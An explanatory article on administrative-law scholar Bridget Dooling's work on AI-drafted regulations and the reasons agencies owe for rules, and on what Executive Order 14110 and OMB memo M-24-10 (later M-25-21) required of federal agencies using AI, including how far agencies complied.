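# Bridget C. E. Dooling on AI in federal agencies, with Executive Order 14110 and OMB memo M-24-10

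## Dooling's career and writing on AI in government

Bridget C. E. Dooling is an American scholar of administrative law, the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. She teaches at Ohio State University. Before entering academia, she spent more than ten years in the White House office that reviews draft federal regulations. Much of her research concerns who writes those regulations, whether agency employees, private contractors or, more recently, AI systems.

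That research touches on two Biden-era policies. President Biden issued *Executive Order 14110*, a broad directive on developing and using artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, on March 28, 2024 to tell agencies how to govern their own use of AI, and replaced it in April 2025.

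Dooling does not appear to have written an article, comment letter or testimony about Executive Order 14110 or OMB memo M-24-10. Her work on regulatory review and on AI drafting is relevant to both, but readers who apply it to them are mostly drawing their own inferences.

### OIRA and the making of a regulation

OMB, part of the president's executive office, draws up the federal budget and issues management instructions that bind agencies. It also contains the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes as the government's regulatory review apparatus. President Reagan gave OIRA the job of reviewing regulations in 1981. Agencies must send OIRA drafts of significant regulations (broadly, those that have large economic effects or raise new legal or policy questions) before publishing them. OIRA's desk officers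 check the economic and statistical analysis behind each draft and collect the views of other agencies and White House staff. The office also oversees federal paperwork, privacy and statistical policy. Its staff is small, with about 67 full-time employees in November 2023, according to Chenok and Dudley (2024), in *Building On Regulatory Foundations and Bridging to the Future*.

Dooling worked at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, as an attorney, a senior policy analyst and a deputy chief, according to her faculty page at Ohio State's Moritz College of Law. She was a career official, a civil servant who stays on when administrations change. She then became a research professor at the George Washington University (GW) Regulatory Studies Center, whose founder, Susan Dudley, had run OIRA under President George W. Bush. Almost three years before Executive Order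 14110, she served on the Biden-Harris transition team, in the group that reviewed OMB. By November 2023 she had moved to Ohio State as an assistant professor of law.

A regulation, or rule, is a binding legal requirement that an agency issues under power Congress has given it. The Department of Transportation's rules on gas pipelines and freight trains are examples. A published rule has two main parts. The regulatory text goes into the Code of Federal Regulations and binds the people it covers. The preamble explains what problem the agency saw, what evidence it relied on, which alternatives it rejected, and how it answers objections. The preamble is often far longer than the text, so it is the obvious place to save labor with a text generator. It is also the part that most concerns Dooling, because it contains the agency's reasons.

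Most rules go through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, citing its legal authority, giving the terms or at least the subject of the proposal, and telling the public how to respond and by when. Anyone may comment. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days for comments, according to the Progressive Caucus Center's *APA Rulemaking Explainer*. If a subject is unusually new or contested, an agency may ask for views even before it has a proposal. Staff read the comments, check the claims in them and decide what to change, and the agency then publishes a final rule with its reasons. A significant rule goes to OIRA before the proposal and again before the final version.

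Agencies look to public comments for facts, data and arguments they had missed. They generally may not settle a question by counting letters for and against, so ten thousand copies of one letter may count for less than a single objection from an engineer.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs this process. Under the APA, a court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges look for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its final choice, a requirement lawyers call reasoned decisionmaking, according to an essay on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The agency must also consider significant comments and respond to them, with wide but limited discretion in how it does so. In a passage quoted by Notice & Comment, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many challenges to federal rules, warned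 that an official who relies on badly skewed staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments. Judges were therefore concerned about how much reading and thinking an official may delegate well before anyone proposed delegating it to software.

### From contractors to AI

Dooling came to the subject of AI through a study of contractors. On May 10, 2022, she and Rachel Augustine Potter, a political scientist, completed a report on private contractors in rulemaking for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work and recommends improvements. They surveyed agencies' rulemaking contacts and interviewed forty-five officials, contractors and experts. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Series on Contractors in Rulemaking*, they found contractors helping with nearly every task, including reviewing public comments, doing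 specialized research and writing the regulatory text. Many people had assumed that rulemaking was "inherently governmental", the legal label for work that only government employees may do. Two law review articles followed, "Rulemaking by Contract" in 2022 and "Regulatory Body Shops" in 2024.

In the same period, Dooling and six other researchers studied problems with the public comments that agencies receive. Advocacy groups had learned to send agencies huge numbers of near-identical comments, and some senders used the names of people who did not exist or had never written. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received nearly 23 million comments on its net neutrality proposal, millions of them under such names. The researchers concluded that false names were less likely to mislead an agency than one might expect, because staff give more weight to a comment's content than to its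 apparent sender.

Brookings' *Robotic Rulemaking* (2023), an essay that Dooling wrote with Mark Febrizio, a policy analyst at the GW center, combines both lines of work. It appeared on April 4, 2023, almost seven months before Biden's order, when ChatGPT was a few months old. Dooling and Febrizio asked the chatbot for several paragraphs objecting to a Department of Labor proposal. It produced text comparable to that of a mass comment campaign, and readily turned it into a comment in favor when they asked. Much of the essay deals with such comments. The rest covers agencies' own use of the technology, where Dooling and Febrizio saw both promise and a conflict with existing ideas about who does the government's thinking. They discussed the essay a month later on the Lawfare podcast, in Rozenshtein, Patja and colleagues (2023), *Bridget Dooling and Mark Febrizio on Robotic Rulemaking*.

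On November 16, 2023, a little over two weeks after the order, the GW center and the IBM Center for The Business of Government held a conference on regulatory practice. Dooling led a session on whether OIRA was still fit for purpose. Chenok and Dudley, who edited the proceedings, report that participants divided evenly on whether the office had the capacity to do its job, and that some wanted it to hire more subject specialists, including in artificial intelligence. The organizers barred anyone from attributing remarks to individual speakers, so this account does not show what Dooling thought. David Bray of the Stimson Center and Andy Fois, the chair of ACUS, led a different session on generative AI, and its program included the order and OMB's coming guidance. But the discussion there was mostly about public comments, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* (2024) and the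 published proceedings.

Dooling's position on AI became sharper in 2025, as the Trump administration looked for faster ways to remove regulations. An agency generally has to write a new rule to repeal an old one, which typically takes about a year, so automatic drafting is appealing. At an event in Washington that July, covered in Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence could supercharge Trump's deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls* (2025), Dooling objected to using AI to speed up the writing of rules, whether to create or repeal them, and told the audience, "When it comes to reasoning, we can't outsource it." She said it made sense for agencies to use AI to help check whether companies were following existing rules.

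Dooling makes her full argument in *Ghostwriting the Government*, a 2025 article in the *Marquette Law Review*. She contends that officials who owe the public reasons for a decision cannot have others write those reasons for them. The article covers legislators and judges as well as agencies, and speechwriters and law clerks as well as machines. AI is its newest example, but the theory does not depend on AI.

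In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. Dooling's comment to the reporters was milder than her speech the previous summer. She said it would make sense to try such tools with "a lot of skepticism", and that producing a lot of words doesn't necessarily produce a good government decision. The two statements are compatible if trying a tool stops short of letting it write the agency's reasons, which is roughly where Dooling draws the line elsewhere.

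Later in 2026 she and Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, organized a series of essays on AI and the APA for Notice & Comment. Dooling's contribution, *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, is a short and rather impatient piece about the vocabulary people use to sell AI to regulators. She accepts that many uses are good, such as finding regulations that refer to repealed statutes or spotting patterns of fraud in large datasets. But she complains that saying no to the rest has become harder than it should be.

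Her newest article, posted in September 2026 and due to appear in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, starts from the fact that agencies now use AI to write regulations. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), someone who wants to challenge a rule because a machine improperly wrote it must first know that a machine wrote it. Agencies do not disclose this for particular rules, and AI-generated text can pass undetected. Under the "presumption of regularity", courts assume that officials have done their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. If nobody outside the agency can get such evidence, a strong legal duty to reason may have little effect in practice. This is a real difficulty for the position Dooling took in *Ghostwriting the Government*, and to her credit, she raised it herself.

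### The order and the memo in Dooling's record

OMB released a draft of the memo on November 1, 2023, and its *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) invited the public to respond by December 5. One of its eight questions was how agencies should take advantage of generative AI, given adequate safeguards. Research groups such as Stanford RegLab (2023) sent letters, but no letter from Dooling is known. Neither her list of publications at Ohio State nor her posts on Notice & Comment include a piece about the order or the memo.

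The GW center published a quick reaction to the order on November 8, 2023, *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, by GW law professor Aram Gavoor. Dooling had left for Ohio State by then. Gavoor predicted that the White House would struggle to coordinate so much policy, that agencies would claim authority over the same conduct, and that the government had too few AI experts to carry out the order. He also expected the compliance burden to fall hardest on newer companies that had no say in its design, and courts to resist agencies that stretched old statutes to cover a new technology.

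Each year Dooling compiles a reading list of the administration's main documents on regulatory policy for a conference of administrative lawyers. Notice & Comment's *Modernizing Regulatory Review* (2023) includes items as late as November 9, ten days after Biden signed the AI order, but omits the order. The 2024 edition runs to October 2024 and omits both the order and M-24-10. AI does come up in the two lists, in an entry on another Biden order, from April 2023, that directed OIRA to consider guidance on computer-generated comments.

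These gaps have limited significance, because Dooling asked readers to tell her what she had missed, and her subject was how the government makes rules for everyone else, whereas M-24-10 dealt with agencies' own use of AI. Still, the lists include customer service and the simplification of benefit forms, so an OMB memo on agencies' use of AI would have fit. In 2023 and 2024, she probably regarded the order and the memo as technology management, a field close to her own.

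The pattern continued after the change of administration. Notice & Comment's *Trump Regulatory Policy* (2025) lists five OMB memos from that year but leaves out M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10. Dooling did include a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting unit, to use generative AI to help find and rescind half of all federal regulations. She wrote that the results of DOGE's deregulatory efforts were "far from clear".

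The closest Dooling comes to discussing OMB's AI memos in these writings is a passing quotation. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act*, she and Ascher observe that the White House has called for "Accelerating Federal Use of AI", the opening words of M-25-21's title. They cite the phrase as a sign of where policy is heading, then turn to what agencies have done with AI since, without discussing the memo's terms.

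## What the 2023 order and the 2024 memo required of agencies

Much of Executive Order 14110 concerned AI companies and the wider economy, but Section 10 dealt with the government's own use of AI. It required OMB's director, without naming OIRA, to tell agencies within 150 days how to adopt AI and control its risks. The director, Shalanda Young, signed M-24-10 on March 28, 2024, the 150th day.

The order dictated much of the memo's content. It directed OMB to require a chief AI officer at each agency, set minimum practices for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, and name specific uses that would fall under those practices by default. Biden also wanted agencies to use more AI. Section 10 of the order discouraged blanket bans on generative AI and told agencies to give staff secure access to it, at least for experiments and routine, low-risk work.

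The memo covered independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission, which Biden's order had left out. OMB relied on two statutes to include them, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. Neither document covered AI inside national security systems, and OMB excused the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. The memo also did not govern regulations that agencies write about other people's AI.

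### Chief AI officers and governance boards

Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer. The officer advised the agency head, kept an inventory of the agency's AI use cases, wrote its plan for complying with the memo, and oversaw the minimum practices. OMB also expected the officer to find promising uses, remove obstacles to them, and promote AI's benefits inside the agency and in public. The same person was therefore responsible for promoting AI and overseeing the safeguards on it, and could also waive those safeguards.

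OMB required the chief AI officer at each of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act to be a member of the Senior Executive Service or someone of equivalent rank. At other agencies, the minimum rank was GS-15, the top grade on the main federal pay scale. Agencies could give the title to an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that official had significant expertise in AI.

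The 24 large agencies also had 60 days to convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary chaired it, the chief AI officer was vice-chair, and the full board had to meet at least twice a year. Its members came from offices such as budget, procurement, privacy, civil rights and legal counsel.

Two of the duties required agencies to publish records. Within 180 days, each agency had to publish a compliance plan or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. Each agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community also had to publish its inventory every year and, from 2024 onward, mark which uses affected rights or safety.

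### Which uses counted

AI was rights-impacting if its output "serves as a principal basis for a decision or action" about "a specific individual or entity". The decision or action also had to have a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on that individual's or entity's civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, equal opportunity (in areas such as housing, credit and jobs), or ability to access or apply for critical government services. The limit to a specific individual or entity makes the definition harder to apply to regulations, which usually bind whole classes of people.

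Under OMB's definition, AI was safety-impacting if its output "produces an action or serves as a principal basis for a decision" that could significantly affect the safety of human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information. The action or decision did not have to concern a specific person. The definition also covered machines that act on their own, such as one that opens the gates of a dam.

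OMB never defined "principal basis", although the phrase helps determine which uses of AI must meet the memo's minimum practices. A score that staff follow in nearly every case would seem to qualify, even if an employee signs each decision, but one filed with twenty other documents may not.

To reduce guesswork, OMB attached two lists of uses it presumed to be covered. The safety list included controlling electrical grids, moving vehicles and detecting weapons. The rights list included identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers, screening job applicants and deciding who is eligible for government benefits. Both lists included medical diagnosis.

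A listed use was presumed to fit the relevant definition if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. This test was easier to meet than the definition's own, which required the AI to be a principal basis for the outcome. A chief AI officer could rebut the presumption with a documented risk assessment of the particular system showing that the use did not fit the definition. The officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days and could not delegate it.

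### The minimum practices, applied to a benefits model

A hypothetical agency pays disability benefits and has more claims than its examiners can handle. It buys a model that scores each application from 0 to 100 for how likely the claim is to meet the legal test. Examiners see the score first and usually deny claims that score below 20.

Eligibility for benefits is on the memo's list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting. If examiners used the score only to choose which claims to open first, the chief AI officer might be able to rebut that presumption. Here the examiners mostly follow the score, so the model is rights-impacting and all the practices apply.

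Before using the model, the agency completes an impact assessment. In it, the agency states the model's purpose and expected benefit, with a measure it can check later, such as days to a decision. It also identifies who could be harmed and how the model might fail, and documents where the training data came from and whether they suit the task. If the model was trained on ten years of past decisions, the agency has to ask whether those decisions were skewed. OMB said agencies should not use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

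The agency would next test the model in conditions close to real ones, using recent claims, including messy and incomplete ones, instead of relying on the vendor's sample. If the vendor would not share its code, the agency could feed in claims and study the scores. Then someone who had no direct part in developing the model, perhaps in the chief AI officer's office, would review the assessment and the test results. OMB called this an independent evaluation, though the evaluator could work for the same agency.

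Because the model is rights-impacting, the agency must take two more steps before launch. First, it checks whether the model performs worse for some demographic groups and whether a seemingly neutral input, such as a ZIP code, is acting as a proxy for race. It must reduce harmful disparities and stop using the model for decisions if it cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Second, it consults the people affected, for instance through listening sessions with disability groups, and uses their feedback.

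Once the model is running, the remaining general practices apply:

- The agency monitors the model for declining performance and for changes in its effect on rights and safety.
- People review its risks at least once a year, with a fresh real-world test.
- The agency deals with new risks as they appear, and stops using the model if it cannot bring them down to an acceptable level.
- Examiners get training, including on automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it.
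- The agency identifies the decisions that the model may not make without additional human oversight.
- The public inventory describes the model in plain language, and applicants get notice that the agency is using it.

An agency has four further duties while it uses rights-impacting AI. It must monitor specifically for discrimination. It must tell claimants when the AI's output has led to a denial, and how to contact the agency or appeal. It must also offer human review of contested results and let claimants opt out of the AI in favor of a human alternative.

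The last two duties applied only "where practicable". The chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out if it would impose undue hardship on the agency, and agencies did not have to offer one for AI used solely to detect fraud.

OMB added no general duty to explain individual decisions. Agencies had to meet any existing duties to explain, and OMB conceded in a footnote that exact explanations of an AI decision may not be technically feasible. The memo's practices mostly concern whether a system works and treats people fairly, and much less whether the responsible official has reasons for the result, which is Dooling's main concern.

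### The deadline and the ways around it

Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to put the practices in place. After that, they had to stop using any noncompliant covered AI until it met the requirements.

An agency that needed more time for a particular use could ask OMB before October 15 for an extension of up to one year. It had to explain the delay, how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and how it would eventually comply. OMB would not renew an extension.

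An agency's chief AI officer could waive a required practice for a specific system after finding in writing that following it would, on balance, put people's rights or safety at greater risk, or would unacceptably hamper the agency's critical work. The officer had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary where the law allowed. OMB also exempted AI from the practices when an agency was only evaluating it for purchase or trying it out in controlled tests.

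Suppose the benefits agency had tested its model by the fall of 2024 but had not arranged the independent evaluation. It could have asked OMB for an extension. Its chief AI officer could also have granted a waiver, but only after making certain findings, such as that the evaluation would seriously disrupt claims processing. Otherwise, on December 2, examiners would have gone back to reading claims without a score.

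### How far agencies complied

In the most systematic outside check, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), a team at Stanford and the Administrative Conference of the United States, looked for public evidence of compliance at 266 agencies. They searched agency websites, AI.gov and search engines for chief AI officers, graded compliance plans against 18 criteria, read fiscal 2025 budget requests and interviewed some of the officers anonymously. Their data end on October 20, 2024, six weeks before the main deadline, so the study covers officers, plans and budget requests but not the minimum practices.

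The researchers could find a chief AI officer at only 80 of the 266 agencies, or 30 percent. Many of the rest were bureaus inside larger departments, and some agencies may have named an officer to OMB but not to the public. Of the 24 large agencies and 11 other sizable independent ones, 33 had named someone. Of the 80 officers, 71 also had another job, most often chief information officer. Only the Justice Department had appointed someone from outside government, a computer science professor. One interviewee thought the officers' council knew too little about AI.

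Of the same 35 agencies, 30 had published a plan or declared that they did not use AI. Under a 2019 order with a similar requirement, 5 of 40 had done so. Many of the plans lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies with full plans, 25 had internal guidance on generative AI, but only 9 explained how their safeguards for it worked. The Social Security Administration had blocked most employees from using outside generative AI services, while the State Department required a person to review everything such tools produced.

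Outside the Defense Department, agencies that requested funds for their chief AI officer's operations asked for $270,000 on average, which would pay for very few of the tests and evaluations the memo required.

Agencies first listed 227 uses as rights- or safety-impacting, and 206 of those received extensions for meeting the minimum practices, according to government figures in MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. About nine in ten covered uses could therefore run past December 1 without meeting every practice. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, for reducing newly found risks and for impact assessments, according to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a government web page. When judging requests, OMB considered how taking the AI offline would affect critical services.

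*AI in Action*, another official account, reports more progress. By December 16, agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80 percent of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. These figures are consistent with the extensions, because a use needed an extension if it lacked even one practice. But fewer than half of the rights-impacting uses had a way to appeal or opt out, the safeguards a rejected claimant would notice first. The December percentages also describe an incomplete set, because the list was still growing. By January 23, 2025, the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted 351 covered uses out of 2,133.

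Privacy advocates mostly liked OMB's requirements but objected to how agencies responded to them. In December 2023, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) praised the draft memo for its impact assessments, independent testing and public inventories, all of which remained in the final version. EPIC's later *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* criticized the agencies' plans. OMB is partly to blame for the plans' shortcomings because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the memo did not require the plans to address every directive.

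The Stanford team, by contrast, wanted chief AI officers to lead the adoption of AI, and feared that short deadlines and a heavy focus on risk were producing "compliance theater" instead. They also doubted that the same process suited agencies at very different stages. OMB had made some allowance for this by offering extensions and waivers and by requiring the large agencies to publish strategies for removing barriers to AI. But a tiny commission with a covered system still had the same list of practices and the same deadline as a cabinet department.

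### What replaced the memo

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but M-24-10 lasted another ten weeks. Congress had required such guidance in the AI in Government Act, so OMB probably could not withdraw the memo without replacing it. On April 3, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which merged the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI.

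| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Trigger for the list of presumed uses | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the decision |
| Who can rebut the presumption | Chief AI officer only | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Minimum practices | Nine, plus six for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
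| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Extensions from OMB | Up to one year | No provision |
| Pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |

More of the requirements survived than the change of tone suggests. Agencies still need chief AI officers, governance boards and public inventories. High-impact AI still requires testing, an impact assessment with an independent review, monitoring, training and human oversight, and agencies must still switch off systems that do not comply. The grounds for a waiver are the same. A named official must now also sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use.

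Most of the lost protections were for people affected by AI decisions. M-25-21 has no opt-out, no separate duty to test for disparities between demographic groups, and no duty to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them. Instead of consulting affected communities, agencies need only give users and the public a way to send feedback. The hypothetical benefits agency would still have to consider civil rights in its impact assessment and plan for any unlawful discrimination it expected. A rejected claimant could still ask for a person to review the decision, but might never learn that an AI score had contributed to it.

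The narrower trigger for the presumption also has practical effects. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among its presumed uses, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That reading is possible because a tool can assist a hiring decision without being a principal basis for it.

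Agencies were slow to publish their new compliance plans. After the September 30, 2025 deadline, FedScoop could find only about 20. When the deadline for the minimum practices passed in April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The answers varied widely, according to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and had pulled back four others. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

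Some agencies reclassified uses as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. This is not necessarily evasion, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The silence from Justice and Homeland Security is more worrying. Law enforcement accounts for 54 percent of Justice's listed uses and 36 percent of Homeland Security's, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

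Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up 105 percent from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Measured against the later 2024 count of 2,133, the increase is about 69 percent. Some of the increase is probably due to better reporting. FedScoop found that NASA alone listed 425 uses, up roughly 2,260 percent.

Some agencies have instead lost staff. In October 2026 an Agriculture Department technology official said that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). M-25-21 still requires human oversight of every high-impact use unless the chief AI officer waives it.

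## OIRA's part in federal AI policy and Dooling's account of its limits

OMB has two jobs in AI policy. It supervises the regulations that agencies write for companies, hospitals and other outside users of AI, and it does this mostly through OIRA, where Dooling worked. It also manages agencies' own use of AI, the only one of the two jobs that M-24-10 covered.

In medicine, the federal government both regulates other organizations' use of algorithms and uses them itself. When OMB asked for comments on the draft of M-24-10, it mentioned a rule that the Department of Health and Human Services had proposed to protect patients from discriminatory algorithms. Such a rule binds hospitals and insurers, and OIRA reviews it in draft if it is significant. When a government-run veterans' hospital used an algorithm to help with a diagnosis, M-24-10's safeguards applied because the government was the user.

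OMB made a similar distinction for law enforcement. An agency did not have to apply the memo to a company's AI tool when examining that tool for violations of the law, but it did have to apply the memo when using the tool to investigate someone else.

### The 2020 guidance on private AI

At the end of President Trump's first term, OMB director Vought (2020) issued a separate memo on regulating private AI, M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. It did not cover the government's own use of AI. Vought wanted agencies to regulate sparingly. Agencies were to compare an AI product's risks with those of whatever it would replace, and to consider voluntary standards or pilot programs as alternatives to a rule. If a product lowered an existing risk, regulations should presumably permit it.

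In M-24-10, the burden of proof ran the other way, and an agency had to show that a system's benefits outweighed its risks before using it. The two positions are compatible because a government can be slow to restrict software used by others and still be strict about software it uses in its own decisions, such as denying someone a pension. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the 2020 memo's scope reasonable but raised concerns about the long-term effect on AI regulation.

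OIRA ran the 2020 process. Its acting administrator, Dominic Mancini, signed OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020), which listed an OIRA official as the contact. In the January draft, Vought promised that every affected agency could comment on any AI rule OIRA designated as significant. The final version went further and placed coordination on AI regulation under Executive Order 12866, the 1993 Clinton order that governs OIRA's reviews. Agencies also had to send OIRA a plan by May 17, 2021, listing their legal authority over AI, the information they collected about it, and any AI rules they were considering.

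### The office that led M-24-10

A part of OMB other than OIRA led the 2024 memo. Clare Martorana, the Federal Chief Information Officer, signed the notice announcing the draft, and her office handled press questions. Outside groups such as New York University's Policing Project (2023) addressed their comments to her. MeriTalk also named Conrad Stosz, OMB's director of AI, as a key player in the final version. OIRA staff may well have commented on drafts, but neither Section 10 of Biden's order nor the memo's provisions on governance and general safeguards gave OIRA a task by name.

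OMB's technology office led the work on the memo, but the memo still overlapped with OIRA's work. When a commenter doubted that OMB could make agencies switch off noncompliant AI, OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) cited the two recent AI statutes and an older power over the government's information resources. That power comes from the Paperwork Reduction Act, the 1980 law that created OIRA.

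The same act affected the memo's tests for bias. Agencies generally need OIRA's approval to collect information from the public, which can include asking people their race or age to find out whether a model works worse for some groups. OIRA could therefore affect how well an agency tested its AI, though it had no say over whether the agency used it. Commenters warned that the approval process would hinder testing. They also wanted OMB to change its Privacy Act guidance so that agencies could link demographic data to people's records. OMB ruled both issues out of scope and based the requirement on data that agencies could readily get.

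Other commenters asked OMB to make agencies' funding depend on compliance. OMB declined to commit to that, saying it had several ways to oversee agencies. Funding is probably OMB's strongest way to pressure an agency over its own technology, but OIRA does not run the budget.

### Computer-generated comments

Biden gave OIRA its clearest AI task in a different order, Executive Order 14094 of April 2023. It directed OIRA's administrator to consider guidance or other tools for dealing with mass comments, comments under false names, and comments written by computers. The order mostly changed how OIRA reviews regulations. It raised the annual economic effect that automatically made a rule significant from $100 million to $200 million, so that OIRA would review fewer rules.

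An instruction to consider guidance is weak, and seven months later people at the November 2023 conference on regulatory practice still wanted clear direction from OMB, or a body like it, on using AI to process comments. Chenok and Dudley report that participants discussed how differently agencies had read the APA. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) interpreted it as favoring immediate posting and acceptance of every comment, even apparent spam, and was reluctant to use CAPTCHA, a test that screens out bots. New York's attorney general later found that at least 18 million comments on the FCC's 2017 net neutrality proposal were not authentic. Regulations.gov, which dozens of other agencies share, added CAPTCHA and limits on automated submissions and has not had the same trouble.

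OIRA is well placed to promote a common approach because it reviews so many agencies' rules. But the FCC, which had the worst problem, is an independent regulatory agency, and in 2017 such agencies did not have to send their rules to OIRA.

### Dooling and her opponents on OIRA's power

Early in Biden's presidency, Dooling argued in *OIRA the Angel; OIRA the Devil*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that outsiders overrate OIRA. She thinks OIRA does not by itself hold up good rules, as some people charge, or guarantee good analysis, as others expect. She had left the office in June 2018 and was weary of hearing people call it obscure but powerful.

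OIRA is small. Dooling put its staff at roughly 50, nearly all of them civil servants, and some work on statistics or privacy instead of regulations. When OIRA reviews a draft, it brings together the economic analysis and the views of other agencies, government lawyers and the president's advisers. Political judgments sometimes override the analysts' objections. OIRA's staff call this "getting rolled".

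Dooling isn't sure that OIRA being overruled is a bad thing. Regulation involves many judgment calls, and she thinks what matters most is whom voters elect to oversee them. Executive Order 12866 doesn't require any one set of concerns to win every time. She concludes that OIRA's role reflects what the president wants it to be. She compares Trump's order requiring agencies to repeal two rules for each new one with Biden's memo on modernizing regulatory review, and advises readers to "choose your presidents carefully". She does accept that coordinating reviews across the government gives OIRA some power, and that it earned a bad reputation in its early years.

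Dooling was responding to *Reviving Rationality*, a book by the law professors Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz. They favor cost-benefit analysis and have urged supporters of regulation to use it to argue for stronger rules. They argue that OIRA should hold agencies to a minimum standard of analysis, and that under Trump it had largely lost "either the desire or ability" to do so. They concede that outsiders cannot see the improvements OIRA makes behind the scenes, but they judge it by the analyses agencies published, which they found poor.

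Dooling says Livermore and Revesz are right to care about the choices that go into an analysis and have consistently offered very good ideas for reform. She objects to the suggestion that about 50 people, mostly civil servants, could or should block the president on discretionary choices. She also thinks that mourning OIRA's lost power exaggerates how much it ever had.

Dooling's reply works better for policy choices than for the analysis behind them. A president may decide whether cleaner air is worth a billion dollars, and a civil servant who loses that argument has little cause for complaint. But a president does not need bad numbers to make that judgment, and voters cannot judge the choice properly if the figures misstate the cost. Livermore and Revesz were partly complaining about manipulated figures, and Dooling leaves their particular examples for others to assess. Still, she is probably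 right about the practical limit, because OIRA's analysts can object to a bad estimate but have no independent power to stop a rule that the president wants.

Revesz later had a chance to put his view into practice as OIRA's administrator under Biden, a post he held when Biden signed the AI order and when OMB issued M-24-10. During his tenure, OMB also revised its 20-year-old guidance on how agencies should analyze regulations. As Dooling's account would predict, the second Trump administration reversed those revisions, according to *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026).

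### Whether OIRA has the capacity

At the November 2023 conference, Dooling led a session on OIRA's purpose and whether the office could still fulfill it. Participants agreed that its original purpose was to have apolitical generalists both mediate between competing interests inside the government and test agencies' analysis. They also agreed that the job had changed as draft rules became more technical, and that staff now needed to understand science and technology as well as economics. Some also worried that the office had become more political, which they thought harmed its image and its analysis.

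According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's summary, which names no speakers, half the participants thought OIRA had enough capacity and pointed to its staff's analytical skill and institutional memory. Critics noted that the staff of about 67 had hardly grown while the demands on it had increased dramatically. Some opposed hiring many more specialists because they feared a much bigger staff would slow the office. Some admired South Korea's reviews of the rules for whole fields, such as autonomous vehicles, but OIRA could not do such reviews without more people.

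An AI specialist would help OIRA question the Department of Transportation about a rule on driverless trucks, for example. Hiring one would improve OIRA's advice, but by Dooling's reasoning, others could still overrule the specialist.

### What changed in 2025

Dooling's argument fits much of what happened to Biden's AI policies, though she has not applied it to them. After Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he ordered his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). OIRA could not have protected the 2023 policies, and on Dooling's account it would have been wrong to try.

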